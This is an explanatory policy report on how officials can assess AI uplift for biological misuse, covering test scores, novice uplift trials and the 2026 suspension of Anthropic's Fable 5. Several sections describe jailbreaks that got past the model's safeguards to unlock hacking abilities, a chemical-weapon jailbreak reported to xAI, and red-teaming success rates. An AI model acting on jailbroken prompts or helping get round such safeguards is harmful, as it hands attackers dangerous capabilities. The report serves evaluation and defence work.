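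These writers object to letting a score dominate the decision, but none wants to abandon testing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend mandatory evaluations before release, with a federal body such as CAISI setting the standards. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in model evaluation alongside surveillance, medical countermeasures and attribution.

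Panjabi (2026), who serves on that commission, proposes a way to avoid this in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting because his team had agreed beforehand to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and records from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases. He wants similar triggers for AI, each with an action attached.

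| Panjabi's trigger | The action he attaches to it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement | Independent evaluators probe models before release |
| Somebody orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
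| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories, and of benchtop DNA synthesisers |

A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question would not set off any of these. That would spare a government from reacting to every alarming conversation, and it fits the sceptics' point that answers are only a small part of what an attack requires.

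However, the triggers are harder to use than the one for bird flu. Officials could check for unusual case numbers within hours, and the result settled a specific question about briefing the president. "Substantially" is not defined by a number, and recognising either a novice's success or a fall in the experience required would probably take an uplift study. A suspicious DNA order is easier to observe, but officials can identify the sequence as AI-generated only if the tracing tools already exist. Most of the attached actions are also preparations that take months, so a government would need to add decisions a minister can make immediately, such as asking a developer to restrict a model when a DNA supplier reports a suspicious order.

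On the first day, a minister who followed this approach would try to find out who had been using the model, and for what, by asking intelligence agencies and the model's developer. Officials would look for unusual illness in hospital data, ask DNA suppliers to review recent orders, and check stocks of tests and treatments. These steps are worth taking whether or not the model proves dangerous, but they don't settle what to do about the model. Officials would have to start testing it at the same time, and the testing may need the same few specialists as the other steps.

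## Do test scores predict what people can do?

A capability evaluation gives a minister a score, but the decision depends mainly on uplift. If scores predict uplift well, officials can act on a high score with some confidence; otherwise, it is mainly a reason to find out more. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an AI safety evaluation like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Researchers have measured answers to written questions, written plans, and physical work in a wet lab. So far, models have looked much more helpful on written tasks than in laboratory work.

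### Answers to virology questions

Jasper Götting of SecureBio and others published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, and they leave out explicitly hazardous material. The version that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image.

Each question presents several statements, and the person or model has to pick out every true one. Experts averaged about 22%, although they could use any resource except language models and colleagues. This all-or-nothing scoring understates their knowledge. If a question has five statements and somebody judges each one correctly 74% of the time, they will get all five right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Somebody who judges 90% of the statements correctly would score 59%. A model can therefore score nearly three times as high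 as the experts with far less than three times their knowledge.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on test questions in their own specialties in early 2025. In November 2026, the developers of a model called Beam ranked it among the highest-performing models on the 107 test questions without images, where experts scored 21.1%, but warned against applying the result to the full test.

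The VCT no longer works as a rule-out test for the leading models. It may still separate stronger models from weaker ones, so the fact that models outscore the experts does not by itself mean the test is saturated.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes the VCT as a measure of relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. During the test, nobody tries to act on the model's answers.

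### Marks for written plans

RAND's January 2024 exercise, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, scored people's work rather than a model's answers. Teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model, and experts judged how workable the plans were. The exercise found no significant difference between the two groups, a result that Peppin and colleagues cited but that is now dated. The evidence was weak even at the time, because participants worked in teams, which left far fewer plans than people to compare, and because the models' safeguards hindered them.

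*Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (Último Segundo, 2026) describes a similar test that Anthropic ran in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. One group had only the internet, while the other could use Claude without its usual protections. Specialists marked the plans. Anthropic reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times the control group's average, and they made fewer of the errors that the specialists considered important.

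That figure is a ratio of average marks for written plans, and it would be the same if the average had risen from 10 to 25 out of 100 or from 39 to 99. Nobody tried to carry out the plans. A plan can earn most of the marks and still fail because of a single mistake, so 2.53 times the marks does not mean 2.53 times the chance of success. The specialists also assessed important errors separately, which partly addresses this problem, but a plan with fewer fatal errors still fails if any remain.

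Trials of this kind have usually been small, some with only 8 to 10 participants. But the result was inconvenient for Anthropic, which responded with stricter safeguards, so there is less reason to suspect that the company sought it. Anthropic also tested people on basic laboratory procedures in 2024 and found no evidence that Claude improved their performance. The two results may differ because of the task, the model or both.

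### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices the kind of problems that evaluators usually give to models. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy took written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, and typically did one longer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those using models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

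Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points. That made them about 3.4 times as accurate. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they grow faster than the chance itself. The figure of "more than four times as accurate" in the Belfer Center report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues appears to be this odds ratio.

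On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, compared with 31.0% for experts. In molecular biology, experts still scored higher, at 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. These comparisons probably favour the novices slightly, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues say that the novices had ample time.

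On one virology design problem, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, which is no clear difference. Everybody had received the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. This suggests that models may help novices on other problems partly by finding the right source. However, the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help, which may also have affected the result.

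Models often did better alone than novices did with them. On the molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice as high as the novices who used them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers take this as a sign that working with a model helps on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found questions from that test posted in full online, which may have inflated the novices' score.

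The novices were also overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a written test, because they can waste a week of work.

The study has several other weaknesses. Ten people produced most of the results on written tests, and some participants had experience of testing language models or writing prompts, which an ordinary novice lacks. Participants also knew whether they had access to a model, and may have tried harder or expected more when they did. The researchers call the effect of models on physical laboratory work an urgent open question.

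### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest published attempt to answer this question is a trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers.

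The participants faced five tasks, which together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette;
- growing cells;
- assembling DNA;
- producing a virus;
- measuring RNA.

The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

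Before the trial, the researchers had chosen their main outcome: completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

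The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, so these results don't show uplift. They don't rule it out either, because so few people in either group finished. Two more successes among the 77 people with models would have put that group ahead. The ratio of the completion rate with models to the rate without them is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

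The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. Subject experts and practised forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even so, 4 successes among the 77 novices with models make a true completion rate above about 13% unlikely, so the 27% prediction was almost certainly too high. Strong written scores were a poor guide to how these novices would perform in the laboratory with these models.

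Other measurements favoured the models. Participants with access to them finished the cell task about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached 21 of them. This could matter because people who get further in eight weeks may succeed if they have longer.

Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for task difficulty and participant skill. Using all the results gives a more sensitive estimate than counting the nine people who finished. They estimated that a novice was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with language models as without. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. The probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. This estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been with more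 successes, because the researchers chose this analysis after the low completion rates had become clear.

Whether this result helps an official depends on how large an uplift would call for action. A government that would act only if a model tripled novices' success can take some reassurance from an upper limit of 2.62, at least for mid-2025 models. The result is less reassuring for a government that would act on a 50% increase, because 1.5 is close to the middle of the range. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reaches a similar conclusion, reporting "some confidence there was not a large effect" and signs of modest help. Righetti, who also co-authored the trial, estimated that the chances of people without biology PhDs would rise by a factor of 10 or 11. That is far above the upper limit, but he was describing a future model.

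The multiples from these studies look comparable, but each is a ratio of something different.

| Study | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | Average marks for a written plan |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Odds of a right answer on a computer |
| Hong and colleagues, planned comparison | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Shares of people who completed the core laboratory tasks |
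| Hong and colleagues, later estimate | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Chance of success at a typical laboratory task |

The trial differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias its result in either direction. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made their work easier, but they could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, which made it harder. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. An average over 77 people is weak evidence of what the most capable or determined of them could do with more time.

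### Where the models gave wrong advice

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that undermines the natural conclusion that novices in the trial knew what to do but lacked the practical skill to do it. The researchers examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right method for joining them. A sufficiently good model could have made both choices for them from the information available.

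According to the trial's records, 60 people in the model group asked for materials and 56 of them asked for the correct ones, but only 12 then completed the task. This doesn't establish that most failed at the bench, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed what they used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA assembly task | People in the model group |
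|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

So only 29 people had a set-up that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 people are counted. This helps to explain why DNA assembly was the only one of the five tasks in which the model group did worse than the internet group, even though it might have seemed an obvious task for a language model to help with. It was also the task that depended most on getting the right answer from the data.

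If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable set-up and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got the set-up right may also have been more careful or skilled at the bench. Those who succeeded would still have had to produce a virus to complete the core tasks. Even so, part of what looked like a lack of manual skill resulted from wrong information, which newer models may not give.

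Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Their analysis makes a larger effect more plausible but can't show its size, because checking a new model's reply to an old question doesn't establish whether a novice would have believed it, understood it or carried it out.

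The analysis also suggests a way to improve written tests. Experts' carefully worded questions did not reveal how poorly the models would help these novices. Evaluators could instead give a model the vague, incomplete prompts that real novices typed and check whether its advice would have led to a workable experiment. This test would still leave out the bench work, but its score should be a better predictor of what novices can do than a score on a virology examination.

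### How hard the practical skills are

Experiments can show which tacit skills novices learn quickly and which they don't, although people often treat tacit knowledge as a single barrier. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biology is more like plumbing or surgery than most other sciences, because people learn it by failing repeatedly under an experienced mentor. Even pipetting can take a student more than 50 attempts to learn. On this view, better instructions from a model do little to reduce the main difficulty.

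Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that “tacit knowledge” combines skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, can learn to follow a whole procedure or recognise common failures in weeks to months, and need years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

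In support, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical subjects that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering biology. These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but are much weaker evidence about what a person working alone can do, since students usually have teachers and teammates to correct them.

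The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports both sides. So few participants could pipette accurately at first that the researchers introduced an easier standard on the second day to let people move on. This fits Olvera's account. But 55% of the participants who had only the internet and no teacher grew cells successfully. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. This result supports Jia and colleagues, at least for some skills. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, so people who can learn one technique may still be unable to complete a sequence of them.

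Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. People may learn some tacit skills by watching others, even if they can't learn them from text. Of the participants who had models, 40% never uploaded an image to one. A model that could watch a novice through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened might teach more than the models in the trial did.

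A future trial could give a third group complete, correct instructions written by specialists for the same benign tasks. This would help show whether participants fail because of bad advice or lack of skill. If the third group failed as often as the group with the internet, improving a model's written advice would probably not help either. If most of the third group succeeded, the quality of the advice would be the main limit, and improvements in models could quickly raise novices' success rates.

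Machines may also reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. The robot succeeded in all three real experiments, a better record than the model had in simulation, so the simulation score understated what the system could do. In the real experiments, researchers returned any error messages to the model until the program ran, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own work thoroughly. Three successes are too few to establish a reliable rate, since a system that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about once in 20 tries. The experiments also required an expensive robot and people who knew how to set it up.

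### Why the results diverge

Experts write most test questions, so the questions contain the relevant facts and the correct technical terms. A novice may not know which details to mention. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why the models' strong test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. The other reasons they suggest are that novices had difficulty spotting wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions. How much participants used the models did not predict their success at growing cells.

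In medicine, too, a model's test scores can fail to predict how well people do with its help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found that language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of test cases. Members of the public who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without the models. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure. Participants only had to describe a written case to the model and use its answer, so manual skill cannot explain the gap.

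Laboratory work also involves many decisions, and mistakes accumulate. If a procedure requires ten correct decisions and a model has a 90% chance of advising correctly on each, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, although a test that marks each question separately would give it a score of 90%. A novice may not discover a mistake until the experiment fails, and may not know which decision to change.

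Evidence in a real laboratory is messier than in most test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test based on raw experimental data, notes that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests based on figures from published papers may miss this. Most tests also require only one answer to one fixed request. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own test of DNA assembly plans, and says that the test does not directly measure whether a model improves laboratory results.

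Harder tests are beginning to cover some of these decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real experimental projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria reflect the original laboratory's decisions, which may not always have been the best, and each agent attempted each task only once.

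A trained biologist could often supply the hints without help, but a novice usually couldn't. A model's written test score may therefore better predict how much it helps a biologist than how much it helps a novice, even though the policy debate and the largest trials have concentrated on novices. This inference is plausible, but no published randomised trial seems to have measured how much language models help trained biologists in a wet lab.

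### The missing trial

No wet-lab trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as yet to be done. The newest OpenAI model in the 2025 trial was GPT-5, which participants had for only about the last two weeks. Officials who want to know how much a current model helps a novice in the lab therefore have to extrapolate from models more than a year old.

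The effect could be larger now because models make fewer mistakes, work with worse prompts and can increasingly run specialist software, and more people are used to working with them. But the old barriers could still prevent much of this improvement from helping people. A novice who contaminates every sample gains little from a better explanation of the next step. Models most clearly helped with growing cells, but most people managed that task without them.

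Researchers can't yet estimate how fast laboratory success rises with written scores, because they would need laboratory results for several models with different scores. Participants in the trial could switch freely among three companies' models, so it gives one combined result for all of them. The planning and computer studies used different participants, tasks and measures, so their results can't be combined with the trial's to make the estimate.

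A new trial could begin to answer the question by giving the same benign laboratory tasks to three groups, one with a 2026 model, one with a mid-2025 model and one with only the internet. If the newer model scored much higher on written tests but its users did no better in the laboratory, officials would have good reason to give less weight to further rises in written scores when judging what novices can do. If its users did much better, written scores would deserve more weight than the 2025 trial suggests. Including some biology graduates in each group would show whether the result differs for people who can recognise bad advice.

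## What can be tested in hours, days and weeks

A laboratory trial with a current model would give ministers better evidence than any test score, but it takes months and they may have only days. The nearest precedent for deciding that quickly concerned hacking rather than biology. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 after companies reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.

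### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Its safeguards were meant to stop users from accessing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the version for vetted organisations. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

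At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, less than a day after Amazon's call, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone's access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had examined a report that it believed was behind the directive. Anthropic judged that the software flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

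Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) had identified the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, a detail missing from the first statement. All eight models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

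The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so its account comes mostly from unnamed officials. Fortune (2026) reports that officials still maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities after hearing the argument about other models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

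Most outside experts who commented thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. But some commentators blamed Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a researcher who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

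Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the technique. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government had run its own tests, and that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. The final version blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

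Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own findings. CAISI's reported views are compatible, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that needs closing.

### What the retests left open

If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Moussouris and the letter's signatories support it, and it is probably right about the Amazon report.

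Anthropic's account of its retests may not cover everything the government had heard. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, and it retested only that one. The account also omits how many attempts each weaker model needed and whether testers pointed the models towards the flaws, which could have helped them confirm flaws they would never have found by themselves.

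The government may also have had a concern that no retest could resolve. Semafor links the order to fears that China would gain access to the model and copy it. A ban on foreign users makes more sense as a response to those fears than to a faulty filter, and showing that GPT-5.5 finds the same bugs does not address them.

The comparison took less than a day, but the argument over what to do lasted almost three weeks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes this to the lack of a standing process for reproducing a reported jailbreak, trying it on other models and judging its severity.

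### Four severity criteria

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for judging severity, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, but it covers only cybersecurity. The last column of this table is an attempt to apply the scale's four criteria to biology and is not part of the draft.

| Criterion | What the draft asks | What changes in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models? | Evaluators can compare the models' answers, but cannot safely try out the dangerous ones |
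| Breadth | How many different tasks does the same technique unlock? | Little, though breadth may matter more because an attack has several unlike stages |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Most of the effort is in the laboratory, not in prompting the model |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Nothing |

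The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as level 0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero for capability gain.

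By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also score zero. Officials who believed that it unlocked dangerous abilities would have scored it higher. The scale would still have left a dispute, but a narrower one about whether other models could do the same with the same prompting. Testers could have answered this question that Friday.

Anthropic's scale starts from what other models can do, which a developer under pressure had good reason to favour. But CNAS, which published its own four criteria while Fable 5 was still offline, also gives a low rating to abilities that are already available elsewhere. One of its criteria, depth, is missing from Anthropic's scale. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Adding depth would be useful in biology, where an attacker is likely to need help over weeks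 of failed experiments.

### What does not carry over to biology

A tester can check a software exploit by running it against an isolated copy of the software, but nobody can safely check a biological claim this way. The Hindustan Times reports that making the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. A team at Microsoft designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences to test the screening of DNA orders. It did not make any of them, having been warned that doing so might look like developing bioweapons.

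Evaluators must therefore rely on substitutes. Specialists can judge whether an answer is correct, and novices can try similar work with harmless organisms, as they did in the 2025 trial. Both leave some doubt, because specialists may disagree about a method that nobody has tried, and a real pathogen may be harder or easier to work with than the harmless organism.

Outsiders would also find it harder to check the government's interpretation of a report on biological risk. Anthropic could show Amazon's report to Moussouris, who could then criticise the government in public, but an equally detailed report about a pathogen would be too dangerous to pass around.

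*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the same difference in how Anthropic receives reports. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 and publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. To report jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons, researchers must be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some secrecy is sensible here, but a warning can also get lost. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

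An attacker can use a software exploit the same day, but a biological attack takes much longer because it requires physical work. This gives a government some time. However, people can save a model's answers, and suspending the model a fortnight later will not remove their copies. That is a reason to put temporary controls in place early, while testing continues.

Comparison with older models would still work well, but it could easily give a less reassuring result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's tests found Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. A jailbreak that gave full access to the model's biology capabilities would therefore score well above zero on capability gain. A jailbreak that produced only textbook answers might still score zero, so the first job in a crisis would be to find out which kind it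 was.

Anthropic's broad block on biology was ready at launch, but narrowing it took several weeks of rewriting the rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In an emergency, a developer could probably impose a similar broad block fairly quickly, but researchers might wait weeks for a narrower one.

### A timetable

| Time available | What evaluators can do | What the result can support |
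|---|---|---|
| Hours | Confirm the report, run automated tests, and put the same requests to older and open-weight models | A temporary block on some topics, or a decision that the report is nothing new |
| Days | Have experts probe the model and skilled testers attack its safeguards | Extending, narrowing or lifting the temporary controls |
| Weeks | Run small studies of people doing written or computer tasks | A longer restriction, if the effect is very large |
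| Months | Run wet-lab trials | Rules for later models |

These periods assume that the tests, staff and access are already in place. If evaluators first have to negotiate access with the developer or write questions, the work in the first row could take weeks.

### Hours

Testers can confirm very quickly that a safeguard has failed, because one clear success is enough. According to CNAS, UK AISI found within six hours a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. Getting malicious answers to single questions from Fable 5 took a few hours.

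Automated tests of capability also run within hours, but their margins of error can be several percentage points. Suppose a model answers 55% of the 322 questions in the original Virology Capabilities Test correctly. If the questions are a fair sample of the problems that matter, the standard error is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 322, or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 5 points either way, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 60%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions, nearly 1,300, and writing that many good questions would take much longer than a few hours.

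The Hindustan Times gives a range of 55% to 61% for recent models on this test. If an older model scored 55% and the suspect model 61%, the 6-point gap could be chance, because treating the two scores as separate samples gives a margin of error of nearly 8 points on the difference.

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely if both answered the same questions and someone kept the individual answers. Suppose the models differ on only 60 questions, with the new model right on 40 and the old one on 20. The new model leads by 20 questions, or 6.2 points, and the margin of error falls to about 4.7 points. Because the lead exceeds the margin, it is unlikely to be due to chance. An agency that had stored only the older model's total score could not make this calculation, and it could not rerun the test if the developer had retired that model.

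### Days

Within days, specialists can question the model at length and judge whether its advice is correct and whether an attacker could find it elsewhere. Mixing in unlabelled answers from older models would help, because specialists who know they are examining a dangerous model may find danger in ordinary answers.

Testing safeguards properly also takes days, because a test that stops after a few hours can miss weaknesses. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes UK AISI's Xander Davies, who said that after the first few hours with Fable 5 his team needed two more days of dedicated work to extend the jailbreak. The extended jailbreak sometimes worked for tasks in which the model takes several harmful steps as an agent.

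A string of failed attacks is much weaker evidence than one success. If testers make 30 independent attempts and none works, the true success rate could still be about 9.5%. At that rate, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.905³⁰, or about 5%, and it is lower only if the success rate is higher.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
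| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a safeguard never fails in testing, three divided by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on its failure rate. Supporting Anthropic's claim that its new classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time would therefore take about 300 attempts with no failures, or more if there were a few. Software can make 300 attempts quickly, but a handful of biologists writing careful requests may manage only 30 in a day or two.

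More attempts to break a model's safeguards make a test more informative only if they resemble what a capable attacker would do. SC Media reports that a public competition to break Fable 5's safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, on simpler tasks. UK AISI's specialists, however, made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak in a few days.

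### Weeks

Evaluators with a few weeks can study people using the model, as well as the model itself. A team with volunteers and graders ready could probably finish a study like Anthropic's planning trial with Claude Opus 4 in two or three weeks.

The difficulty is recruiting enough people. Suppose access to a model doubles the success rate from the 6.6% seen in the internet-only group of the 2025 laboratory trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the conventional 5% significance level, a study needs about 320 people in each group. The total of about 640 is more than four times the 153 who took part in the trial.

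The number depends heavily on how often people succeed without the model and how large an effect matters.

| Success without the model | Success with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | about 100 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

A quick study should therefore use tasks that a fair number of people can complete unaided. Even then, it will detect only large effects. With 20 people in each group and a success rate of 20% without the model, the rate with the model would have to reach about 62% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A finding of no significant difference would not rule out a doubling of the success rate, so it would not give a minister enough reason to lift a restriction.

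If such a small study finds a clear effect, the effect is probably large, although small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The finding would still be about written or computer work, which has been a poor guide to what novices achieve in a laboratory. It would be a good reason to keep temporary controls for longer and begin a laboratory trial.

### Months

Active Site published the results of the 2025 trial in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended. In that time, four new frontier models with better biological capabilities appeared, according to the Hindustan Times. A government running its own trial could read the results as soon as the analysis finished, but shortening the eight weeks of laboratory work would give novices less time to learn from their failures.

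A trial large enough to detect a doubling would need 640 people. A laboratory of the same size that took in 153 people every eight weeks would need a little over four rounds, or about eight months, not including analysis. Several laboratories working at once could cut this to about two months, at a much higher cost, if they trained staff and marked samples in the same way.

A wet-lab trial of a new model therefore cannot inform the first decision about it, but trials of older models can help evaluators interpret its results on the quick tests. If trials showed that an older model tripled novices' success, evaluators would have reason to be more suspicious from the start of a new model that clearly outscored it on those tests.

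### What has to be ready beforehand

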